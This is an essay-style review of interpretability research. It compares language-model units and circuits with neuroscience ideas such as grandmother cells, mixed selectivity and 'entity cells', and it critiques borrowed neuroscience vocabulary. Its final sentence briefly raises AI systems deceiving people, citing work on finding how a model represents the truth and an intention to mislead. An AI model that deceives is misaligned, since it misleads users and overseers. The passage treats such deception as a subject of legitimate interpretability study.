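Many researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought explanations in terms of single units would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 458,752 feed-forward units. The main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and to "does" than to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

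They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of elements that account for the model's choice. To test a circuit, they replaced every element outside it with its average activation and measured the circuit's faithfulness, the fraction of the preference for the right verb that remained. For example, if the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the gap is zero when every element has its average value, a circuit that produces a gap of 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's elements with their averages, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. They chose the elements using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

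The result depended heavily on where Arora and colleagues measured. A feed-forward block adds up its units' outputs and passes on the sum, a list of 4,096 numbers. Earlier comparisons had treated these numbers as the "neurons", but no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, so they are not a privileged basis. A single active unit typically changes nearly all of them a little, so a circuit made of these numbers may need thousands of elements to reproduce what one unit does. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this sum, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

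Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage because of how elements were ranked. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates an element's importance by moving its activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same output for the sentence being analyzed. They used the linear version only for ranking and tested the circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 elements were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and units did as well as autoencoder features. The number of distinct units may be lower, because the same unit at two word positions counts as two elements.

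They also compared the two places of measurement in two Gemma 2 models, using integrated gradients. Measuring before the output weights again made circuits about 100 times smaller, close in size to circuits made of autoencoder features.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important units and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit made the model name the state instead of its capital. The results are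 strong for the chosen units, but more than 200 of the 257 remain unexplained.

The agreement test also can't show whether a unit has other functions, because all its sentences test agreement. A unit that helps choose between "is" and "are" may respond to something different in a recipe. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the texts that most strongly activated each unit into separate meanings. It found an average of about five meanings per unit in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers depend on how finely the method divides meanings, but they are compatible with small circuits, because a few hundred units can account for one behaviour even if each also contributes to several others.

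### Are units objects?

Solinsky and Pakhomov reach nearly the opposite conclusion about units. They argue that the comparison with the brain "erroneously bestowed" on artificial neurons the status of biological ones, which are real objects that one can measure and manipulate. In their view, this misled researchers into assuming that each position in a vector must mean something. As counterexamples, they cite units in an image classifier, one of which responded to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to both hedge mazes and toy terriers.

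They attribute such units to the freedom to change axes, which can spread concepts such as "noun" and "singular" over several units without changing the network's behaviour. They accept that nonlinear functions limit this freedom and, to some extent, align concepts with single units. This exception covers the activations that Arora and colleagues measured. The argument is therefore strong against interpreting single numbers in the residual stream, but weaker against interpreting feed-forward units.

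Solinsky and Pakhomov also repeat the figure of 1,000 units per neuron, but even a very simple unit could be the right part to interpret.

Their own experiments also concern agreement, mainly in Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model. When they removed the features that marked a subject as plural, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the singular features had less effect. This suggests that the model treats the singular as the default and marks only the plural, which could not be inferred from the size of a circuit. They got similar results in two larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But neither study compares what units and features reveal about the model's grammar, so the success of one method isn't evidence against the other.

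I think feed-forward units are objects in one useful sense, because the program applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately and not along any other direction in the layer. Each unit is therefore a real step in the computation, but that step need not have a single meaning.

Some researchers look for meaning in particular ranges of a unit's activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the units most important for one concept responded to others, but different concepts tended to produce different levels of activation, with little overlap. Changing a unit only when its activation was in the range for one concept did less damage to other concepts than silencing it completely. Bowers relies on the same kind of separation in suggesting that a cell identifies one's grandmother only if it fires above a threshold.

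Other researchers look for meaning in large groups of units. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, silenced sets of 40,000 to 53,000 units in Qwen3.8-27B, about 4% of the total. After the set for "tipping point" was silenced, the model could no longer identify that pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, but it could still identify the field as ecology. Silencing the ecology set instead left the model able to identify the pattern but not the field. Most units in these sets contributed to several patterns and topics, so Nordfors concludes that sets of units, rather than single units, distinguish them.

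The separation was less clean than this summary suggests. Without the "tipping point" units, the model described the text as "Ecological Nonsense" full of invented terms, and the scoring counted this as a correct topic. Nordfors also doesn't explain how he chose the sets.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in a particular kind of trial, and few could be given a simple label. Yet the researchers could read each aspect of the task from the whole population, even after they removed the information that single cells carried about it. The responses were less varied in trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

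Such mixtures can be useful in themselves. Suppose one neuron is active (1) when condition A holds, and another when condition B holds. No weighted sum of the two gives XOR (one or the other, but not both). A third neuron that is active only when both hold solves the problem, because

A + B − 2 × (A and B)

is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The next cell can then compute the answer by simple addition. The third neuron has to respond to the combination in a nonlinear way. If it just added A and B, it would provide nothing new.

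Findings like these have led many neuroscientists to treat the population of neurons as the basic level of description. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden called this view the "population doctrine" in 2021, in contrast to the older neuron doctrine that Barlow had applied to perception. On this view, a neuron's physical boundary doesn't make it the right part to interpret, because the cells that receive its signals also receive signals from many other neurons.

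There are still reasons to expect the brain to have a privileged basis. Each neuron applies its own threshold, much as each unit applies its own ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also mention the energy that firing uses. If two neurons represent something with the rates (5, 0), the 37-degree rotation gives (4, 3). The pattern is equally strong (its distance from zero is still 5), but it takes seven spikes instead of five. If energy use grows in proportion to firing, concentrating activity in a few cells uses less energy.

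Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that many standard methods for comparing brains and networks disregard what each neuron responds to. They therefore ask whether those responses are arbitrary. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes privileged axes for faces, places and food. The importance of these categories to people may not explain the axes, because artificial networks also develop units selective for classes that have no biological importance for them. The proposed explanation is that such axes improve performance in systems with constraints such as nonlinear functions.

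The face cells that Higgins and colleagues studied provide some evidence that the axes of single neurons are special, since random mixtures of those cells matched the network's units much less well than the individual cells did. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports something similar in area V4 of the visual cortex. Apart from cells that rarely fired, each neuron had its own axis between the images that excited it most and those that excited it least, and its response changed gradually along that axis.

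### Directions that beat single neurons

Even if a single unit's axis is easier to interpret than a random one, another direction may be easier still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared single units with directions that combine many units, using the same method for artificial networks and brains. They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. Then they used another trained network to measure how much the top five images for each unit or direction resembled each other. These measurements matched people's judgements reasonably well for the early layers of an image classifier, but not for later ones.

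In an early layer with 256 units, the directions were more interpretable than the units. Directions were also more interpretable than individual recording sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, in an experiment with 449 sites and 1,379 images of faces and objects. The same was true of directions compared with single fMRI voxels in people who looked at thousands of photographs, and the directions carried over from one person to another better than the voxels did.

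Klindt and colleagues then reanalysed the 159 face cells that Higgins and colleagues had studied. Well-chosen directions that combined several neurons tended to match the factors in the β-VAE networks better than single neurons did. This doesn't contradict the original finding that single neurons matched the factors better than random mixtures of neurons did.

However, the method favours directions over single units. Images in one group produce similar activity across the whole population, so they are likely to look alike, whereas the top images for a single unit need only activate that unit strongly. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for directions in untrained networks, so at least part of it doesn't depend on learning. The experiment also can't show that the brain uses these directions.

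Some mixtures of neurons may be more interpretable than single neurons because the brain stores features in superposition. But this could also happen with no more features than neurons, if the features' axes were rotated relative to those of the neurons. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to show that the population represents more features than it has neurons.

Some comparisons do not rely on single units or neurons. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in image networks of many designs and found some that the networks shared. Two networks, or a network and a brain, could therefore have much in common even if no unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

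### Polysemantic units and mixed-selectivity neurons

Polysemantic units and neurons with mixed selectivity pose the same practical problem. Each responds to several things, but the stimuli that activate it most strongly may reveal only one of them. In both cases, which of those things is present can be distinguished downstream by combining the signal with signals from other units or neurons.

Mixed responses are usually explained differently in artificial networks and in the prefrontal cortex. In superposition, features share units to save space, and the resulting interference is a drawback. In the prefrontal cortex, the combination itself can be useful to the cells that receive it. But artificial networks also have units that compute useful combinations, and the brain may also save space, so finding that a unit or neuron responds to two things doesn't show which explanation applies.

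Concept cells may be a third case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Aniston neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow as a sign that neurons represent several concepts at once, but a learned association seems a better explanation, since the two actresses often appear together. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, features that occurred together usually got separate dimensions if there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, in opposite directions. By that rule, a brain that needed to save space would sooner combine Aniston with someone the patient never saw alongside her. The rule isn't strict, since the networks placed related features close together when space was very short.

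In Cao and colleagues' data, neither looks nor association could explain the responses of 19 neurons, which makes these neurons better candidates for superposition. Some of the responses may have been false positives, so the first step would be to show the same celebrities many more times. Even if the odd combinations persisted, superposition would be hard to prove, because a session with a patient records only a few dozen units and uses a small set of pictures, whereas researchers train a sparse autoencoder on every activation in a layer for an enormous number of inputs.

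## Units tied to one person or place in language models

In April 2026, researchers reported that some language models have units tied to a single person or place, which they called "entity cells" after the grandmother-cell hypothesis. They also changed the activity of one unit at a time and checked what the model could still recall, which nobody has done with concept cells. When they suppressed the unit for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the model became much worse at answering questions about Obama, while its answers about Donald Trump changed comparatively little.

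### Searching half a million units

The researchers chose 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. These included 48 people, 82 places and 6 organisations, and most of the other 64 were titles of films, series or songs. The researchers put each name into prompts such as "The founder of X" and "The reputation of X", which concern different aspects of the same entity. A unit that stands for the entity should respond similarly to all of these prompts.

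To measure this, the researchers first ran 399 general statements through the model and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every unit's activation. They then expressed a unit's activation *a* at the entity's name as a distance from that baseline:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Over all the prompts about one entity, the unit's stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

and the unit with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity. Suppose one unit has z-values of 20 and 22 for two prompts about Obama. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 441. A second unit has values of 10 and 30. Its mean is almost the same, but its standard deviation is 10, so it scores only 40. The second unit also responds to Obama's name, but how strongly depends on what the prompt asks.

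The score is unreliable with few prompts, and the researchers used only two per entity. A third unit with values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 900, higher than the other two, although its response is much weaker. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 18,944 units, or about 530,000, and some will produce two nearly equal values by chance. A high score is therefore only a reason to test a unit further.

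In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of the 200 top units were in layers 0 to 5. The score may favour these layers. Each prompt mentions the attribute before the name, and this early in the model there have been few layers in which information about the attribute could move to the name's position, so activations at that position should vary less from prompt to prompt. However, the same score picked units from a broader and deeper range of layers in four other models, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

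A model also has a reason to form such units early. It often receives a name as several tokens and has to combine them before it can look up any facts, which a single unit can do. Let "new" and "mexico" be inputs that equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't. Then

ReLU(new + mexico − 1)

is 1 for New Mexico and 0 for both New York and Mexico.

### Reversing a unit

To test whether the model needed these units, the researchers asked it questions about each entity while multiplying the unit's activation by a factor. They lowered this factor from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0 turns the unit off. Below 0, the unit's contribution is reversed, and at −3 it is also three times its normal size.

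For 131 of the 200 entities, the model lost recall of that entity without breaking down altogether. This happened more often for places, titles and organisations (105 of 152) than for people (26 of 48).

Reversing a unit is a harsher intervention than silencing it, and it can make a unit look more necessary than it is. Suppose three units all push the model towards "Obama" with a strength of 4 each, and the model recalls facts about him as long as the total is at least 6 (the numbers are invented):

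| Factor applied to the first unit | Push from the first unit | Push from the other two | Total | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| −1 | −4 | 8 | 4 | No |
| −3 | −12 | 8 | −4 | No |

In this example, recall doesn't require the first unit, but reversing the unit destroys recall because it then cancels the contributions of the other two. The second row, where the cell falls silent, corresponds to the experiment on a patient that would match Lettvin's story. The loss of recall in the 131 cases shows that the unit can block access to the model's stored information about the entity. The result at a factor of 0 shows whether recall requires the unit.

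### Activating a unit without the name

The second test worked in the other direction. The researchers replaced the entity's name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the unit to a high value at the X's position. If the unit carries the entity's identity to the rest of the model, the model should answer as it would if the name were there.

In 109 cases where the model could give the correct answer, activating the unit tied to the entity in question produced that answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a unit tied to a different entity.

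This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the unit's activity determined whom the answer was about even though the name was absent. But before activating the unit, the researchers set all the units in that layer, at the position of the X, to their average values for entities in general. These values already gave the model signs of an entity, so the unit only had to specify which one.

The researchers also chose the strength of activation separately for each entity. They moved the unit away from its average by 1 to 200 times the normal distance and reported the best of nine settings. They acknowledge that this could inflate the results, but it can't explain most of the effect. If a wrong unit had a 1.8% chance of producing the answer at each setting, at least one of nine independent attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%. A more serious concern is that no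 ordinary text would push a unit to 200 times its normal distance. At that setting, the result shows how the later layers respond to an extreme signal, which may differ from how they respond when someone types "Obama".

Most of the measurements also used only the first token of the answer. If activating the Paris unit only made words connected with France more likely, the model could answer "France" to a question about the city's country without retrieving a fact. Comparing the result with that of activating a wrong unit would not reveal this, since the wrong unit would make other words more likely. Asking many different questions about each entity would reveal it, because the same associated word can't be the right answer to all of them.

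### The same unit for other forms of a name

The researchers repeated the search for the top unit with names written in different ways. Unit 10,941 in layer 2 ranked first for Barack Obama under aliases and misspellings. One unit ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another for Paris in several languages and scripts. These forms share few or no tokens, so a unit that responded to only one string of letters would not have ranked first for all of them.

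The list of top units for all 200 entities gives a more mixed picture. In four pairs of entities, one name ends with the other. Three of these pairs share a top unit: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in the last two pairs refer to different things, so the shared unit seems to follow the last word of the name. Mexico and New Mexico have different top units, so the unit for New Mexico must depend on more than the last word.

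The 131 entities that passed the reversal test have only 129 different units, because Japan shares a unit with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid shares one with its club. Reversing the Madrid unit presumably removes facts about the club as well.

After Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities still had the same top unit, and 123 passed the reversal test. The two versions of the model share most of their training, so this is evidence that the units are stable within one model, but it offers little evidence about whether other models develop them.

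### Weaker results in other models

The other models gave less clear results. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same family, the top units were again in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. The researchers applied the same two tests to four models from other families, this time activating up to five units at once:

| Model | Passed the reversal test (of 200) | Of those, passed the activation test | Share of all 200 that passed both |
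|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

To pass the activation test, an entity's unit had to restore the right answer to at least 30% of the probability it had when the name was present. If that probability was 0.6, for example, the unit had to bring it back to at least 0.18. The unit also had to do better than no activation and a wrong entity's unit.

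In the four models from other families, a different form of the name led to exactly the same unit in only 30% to 50% of attempts. Reversing a unit in OLMo also damaged recall of the control entity, so even its 37 cases are less specific than those in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers suggest that the mix of training data may explain the differences. The other models may also spread the same information over several units. Research on circuits in Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this second explanation because it traced the model's use of "Texas" to a group of units. The method used here starts by choosing one unit, so it would miss such a group. Either way, these results do not support a general claim that language models have one unit for each person or place they know.

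The choice of entities also limits the claim. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 units, which also serve other functions. If the model stores facts about more than 114,000 people, places, films and other named things, as seems likely, they can't all have their own early unit. Famous names are the most likely to have one because they appear often in the training text. Testing obscure entities would show how quickly the effect fades as names become rarer.

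### Which grandmother-cell claim the units support

The grandmother-cell hypothesis combines three separate claims: only one cell stands for a thing, the cell responds to nothing else, and an observer can interpret its firing without looking at other cells.

The sampling argument against one neuron per concept doesn't apply to the first claim. The researchers searched every unit in Qwen2.5-7B, so finding one for Obama doesn't indicate how many others there are. Activating a single unit was enough for 74 entities to pass the activation test, and adding the four next-ranked units raised this only to 75. These entities may have no other units, or any of the five may be able to identify the entity by itself, in which case activating all of them would add just as little. Activating the second-ranked unit alone would distinguish the two possibilities.

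No experiment directly tested the second claim, that the unit responds to nothing else. The stability score compares an entity with 399 general statements but not with the other 199 entities, so a unit that responded equally to Obama, Trump and every other president could still be the top unit for Obama. The wrong-unit control makes this unlikely for most of the entities that passed, since a unit shared by many people couldn't determine which of them the model talked about. The control doesn't rule out a unit that responds strongly to Obama and also to a type of punctuation or a piece of computer code. Interpreting the unit by itself, as the third claim requires, would mean knowing how much of its activity in ordinary text comes from Obama. Anyone with the model could measure this.

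The results fit better with the idea that the unit provides access to knowledge stored elsewhere. The researchers describe the units as anchors that lead the model to facts spread over later layers. In a further test, they adjusted a whole vector of activations to try to change one fact, the name of Obama's spouse, without changing six others, such as his birthplace and party. A single number can indicate that the question is about Obama, but it cannot separately encode whom he married.

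This resembles the proposal that concept cells point to details stored in the cortex. But the leading account of concept cells concerns memory for personal events, while the facts in PopQA are general knowledge, which neuroscientists call semantic memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe evidence that semantic memory depends mainly on another region, the anterior temporal lobe. People with semantic dementia, which damages this region, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events is relatively preserved. H.M. had nearly the opposite problem. He knew he had once had a birthday party, but he couldn't say where it was or who came.

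A model that has lost the information about whom Obama married is therefore closer to a patient with semantic dementia than to H.M., even though the researchers call the effect "amnesia". Neurons in the anterior temporal lobe would be a more relevant comparison, but researchers have recorded very few single cells there.

### Selectivity in a model of hospital records

The missing comparison between entities is standard in other work. For *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) scored every unit in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, against a list of concepts. They gave the model records from a hospital emergency department and had it predict outcomes such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts were diagnosis codes, from broad ones such as "transport accidents" to specific diseases.

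For each unit and each code, they calculated the mutual information, which is how much the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the patient has that diagnosis. They then ranked all 2,304 units and defined

surprisal = −log(share of units with at least as much information about the code)

selectivity = surprisal for one code / sum of the unit's surprisals for all codes

A unit that ranked high for one diagnosis and near the bottom for all the others would have a selectivity close to 1. The most selective unit reached 0.73, for congenital malformations. Its surprisal was 6.13, meaning it ranked fifth of the 2,304 units for that code. Another unit ranked first for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30 because it also ranked high for other codes. The best combination of the two measures was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and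 Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective units but no grandmother cells.

A unit can rank high without responding strongly. Even if every unit carried very little information about malformations, the fifth-best of the 2,304 would still have a surprisal of 6.13. These units are also single numbers in the vectors that each layer passes on, and the architecture gives less reason to expect such a number to have a meaning than it does for a feed-forward unit. The modest selectivity may therefore partly reflect which part of the model was measured.

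In *ConceptTracer*, a follow-up with a newer version of TabPFN, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the ranks with the mutual information itself. To find out what scores chance would produce, they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times and recalculated. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly informative about, and selective for, a particular code. The best units were for codes that included depression, heart failure and circulatory disease. Malformations and transport accidents were not among them, but this study left out rare codes and may have excluded one or both.

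Knauer and colleagues also point out that a unit's selectivity depends on how many codes are compared. Suppose a unit scores 0.20 for heart failure and 0.01 for each other code. With 23 other codes, its selectivity is 0.20 / 0.43, or 0.47. With 353 others, the same unit's selectivity is 0.20 / 3.73, or 0.05. Anyone who reports that a unit in a language model is selective for Obama therefore has to say how many other people were in the comparison, just as researchers who record a concept cell have to say how many pictures the patient saw.

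### Moving an internal reading without moving the answer

Neither study of TabPFN changed any units, so neither shows whether the selective units affect the model's predictions. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, did intervene, and found a large gap between the effect inside a model and the effect on its output.

One group of researchers tested Llama 3 8B on the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire. Each statement belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, and the model had to name the trait. For each trait, the researchers ranked the statements by a unit's activation and used a score called average precision to measure how close to the top that trait's statements came. If a trait had three statements and they ranked first, second and fifth, the score would be the average of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, or 0.87.

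They then selected the top 30% of units for a trait and set them to unusually high values, while setting the units for the statement's true trait to unusually low ones. They checked the result with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the model's internal activity, and by looking at the word the model produced.

When Harada and Hamada changed units in layer 16, for some traits the probe's prediction switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases. The same kind of change almost never made the model name the intended trait. To shift the model's answers, they had to change roughly 138,000 units throughout the network, and even then the success rate for the best trait was only about 50%. When they aimed for agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "extraversion".

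Part of this gap is expected. The probe reads activity in the layer the researchers just altered, but the model produces its answer many layers later, and those layers can draw on other information. The probe also learned from only 60 statements, so it may rely on directions the model hardly uses. This makes the result a useful warning that even when a classifier can read a concept from a network, or from a patient's neurons, the system may not use the same signal to produce its answer. The activation test on entity units avoids this problem because it measures the answer itself.

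However, the experiment is weak evidence about single units. The selected group was very large, at thirty per cent of all units, and with only about a dozen statements per trait, many of those units will have been selected by chance. The experiment also measured behaviour only by which of five labels the model chose, so it did not test whether the model acted in a more extraverted way.

Smaller groups of units can have large effects on other tasks. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for units in Llama 3 that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Disabling 1.1% of the units, about 5,000, changed the next word's grammatical category in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen units. The researchers liken their findings to those of brain lesion studies.

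Random units are a weak comparison because the researchers picked the 5,000 units partly for their strong influence on the model's predictions. Removing equally influential units with no link to grammar might also change many nouns into verbs, simply by making the predictions worse. The wrong-entity control in the study of entity units is better in this respect because it compares a unit with others chosen in the same way.

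### What changing a unit can establish

Lettvin's story is about removing cells, and recording from a cell can't by itself show what a patient would forget without it. In a language model, researchers can run the same question twice and change one unit's activation the second time, so any difference in the answer must be due to that change.

Even so, a selective loss can mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from early home computers, whose workings engineers understand completely. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing 1,565 of them had no effect, and removing 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others, and a few of those might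 look like "Donkey Kong transistors", specific to that one game.

Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and none is specific to Donkey Kong. That game happened to depend on a circuit that the other games could do without. Testing more games would have changed the apparent specialisation. Jonas and Kording conclude that researchers learn little about a part's function by removing it unless the experiment isolates one function at a time.

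The same caution applies to the entity units, because the published reversal curves compare the target with a control, such as Obama with Trump or London with Paris. However, switching on one unit made Qwen2.5-7B answer questions about a particular entity that the text did not mention, which a part that performed some general step would not do. The chip experiment could not provide this kind of evidence, because switching on one transistor could not start Donkey Kong.

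The nearest equivalent in animals is much cruder. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020) describes experiments in which animals could detect the activation of dozens to hundreds of neurons in the cortex. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating one neuron in a rat's motor cortex can move a whisker, and stimulating one in the area that receives signals from the whiskers produces a weak but statistically significant behavioural response. These experiments show that a single cell can matter in a network of tens of thousands, but the behavioural response shows only that the rat noticed something. An equivalent of the entity experiment would have to activate the cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston and make the person think of her and no one else.

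The missing experiments would be easy to run in a language model. Researchers could set each of the 200 top units to zero in turn and ask two questions about each of the 200 entities, which would take 80,000 short runs. If each unit were tied to one entity, zeroing it would impair answers about that entity and almost no others. The test would also show whether zeroing Japan's unit impairs answers about the Empire of Japan, or zeroing Obama's impairs answers about other presidents. Repeating it with less famous names, and at the activation levels that ordinary text produces, would show how much the result in Qwen2.5-7B depends on well-known entities and extreme settings.

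## What neuroscience vocabulary adds to claims about AI systems

A name taken from neuroscience can change how readers understand a finding, because it reminds them of what they know about brains. But the evidence for units tied to one person or place in a language model would be just as strong if the researchers had not called them "entity cells". The 2021 reports on CLIP's multimodal units used different wording for the same data.

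### One finding in four wordings

Goh and colleagues, who found the units, were careful about what to call them. They considered "grandmother neuron" but noted that the units also respond to associated things, which many neuroscientists would not expect of a grandmother cell. They also considered "concept neuron" but warned that it "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They preferred to think of the units as a visual version of a topic feature, which is active for anything connected with a subject. They were less careful when describing what the units do, and wrote that the Spider-Man unit "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker".

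They also cut the mention of memory from their quotation of Quian Quiroga, and disclosed the cut. He had told *New Scientist* about "conceptual memory-related information", then said that what matters is connecting what one sees to "the rich tapestry of memory". Without those words, his description fits an image network much better.

OpenAI went further in its announcement, writing that the units gave a clue to what may be "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. But abstraction means that many different pictures lead to the same response, and two systems can reach that result by different mechanisms. The cells are also an odd example of natural vision, since H.M. could still see and recognise things after his surgery.

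Kahn (2021) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* that the finding "parallels" one in the human brain. He attributed a comparison to "grandmother" neurons to OpenAI's post, which doesn't use that term. He also wrote that the Halle Berry neuron fired when the patient heard her name, although the patient had only read it. But he did report that many units respond to several kinds of thing, and quoted Goh's modest conclusion that networks may not be "as incomprehensible as we might think".

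The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, makes the strongest claim of the four. It presents a resemblance between artificial and biological neurons as the discovery of the same kind of neuron in an AI system. The article itself is more careful and says the idea of the grandmother cell is now considered outdated.

Four accounts of one finding can't show how the press treats AI in general. Some coverage emphasizes the differences between AI and brains, as in Quanta Magazine's 2025 headline "AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK". But accounts of the CLIP finding went from describing a topic feature to describing a possible mechanism of natural vision, and then a neuron formerly known only from people, though nobody had collected new data in between.

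### The charge of borrowed evidence

Critics of this vocabulary can put their case as an argument:

1. Neuroscientists have evidence that concept cells take part in recognition and memory.
2. That evidence comes from patients and doesn't cover units in artificial networks.
3. When writers call a unit a "neuron" or a "concept neuron", readers tend to assume that it does what the cells do.
4. A shared name is not evidence of a shared role.
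5. Therefore, the name makes claims about the unit seem better supported than they are.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are hard to dispute. Premise 3 is a claim about readers, and it needs the most support.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, give a general account of how new sciences get their words. They argue that researchers in a young field discover things faster than they can name them, so they borrow terms from neighbouring fields, and each term keeps some of its old associations. They compare this to Carl Schmitt's view that modern political ideas, such as the sovereignty of the state, are theological ideas in secular form. Their list of words that AI has borrowed includes "neuron", "synapse" and "memory". One of their main examples is "attention", which in psychology means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal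 is doing, whereas in a transformer it is a calculation of how much weight to give each of the other words in a text.

Floridi and Nobre also describe borrowing in the other direction, with neuroscientists taking "coding", "circuit" and "information processing" from engineering and computer science. If someone says that a cell and a unit both "encode" Spider-Man, part of the likeness comes from the vocabulary, because the description of the cell already uses an engineer's word.

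*Anthropomorphism in AI*, by Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020), focuses more on the language of AI researchers than on that of the public. According to a summary on the Ethics Blog, which their research centre publishes, they object that researchers in brain-inspired AI apply both psychological terms such as "learning" and neural terms such as "synapse" to machines, and that the resulting similarities can be "more verbal than real". They also argue that designers who treat the brain as their main model may overlook methods that work nothing like it.

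*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) recommends plainer terms and describes neural networks as mathematical models that predict outputs from inputs. It adds that the software is unaware of what it is doing. That may be true, but the plainer description doesn't show it, because a brain also turns inputs into outputs.

None of this measures what readers conclude. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* found anthropomorphic terms in 36 of 90 abstracts about language models from a 2022 conference. Its count includes phrases such as "our model solves the problem of", which is unlikely to persuade anyone that a program has a mind. It also covers what researchers write, not how people understand it. A simple experiment could test premise 3 directly. Researchers could give two groups the same account of CLIP's Spider-Man unit, with "neuron" in one version and "unit" in the other, and ask both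 groups whether CLIP can remember Spider-Man. If the answers were the same, the argument would lose that premise.

### What the shared vocabulary is good for

*Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) argues against using neuroscience terms for generative AI but grants that some connections between the fields are real and fruitful. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for these connections. They recommend that interpretability researchers adopt neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which separates three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure and representations it uses, and which physical parts carry out the procedure. In their example, a cash register computes sums, which it could do in decimal or Roman numerals and with mechanical or electronic parts.

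Marr's scheme makes the comparison between CLIP and concept cells more precise by limiting it to representation. In both cases, one element responds to pictures of a subject and to its written name. The two differ in their physical parts and in what they compute, since CLIP's task is to match pictures with captions, whereas concept cells seem to serve memory.

He et al. also pass on warnings from neuroscience. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. The responses of single neurons are often not enough to explain a computation either. He et al. apply the same lesson to deception by AI systems. Besides finding the units involved, researchers would need to define what counts as lying for a model and find out how it represents both the truth and the intention to mislead.

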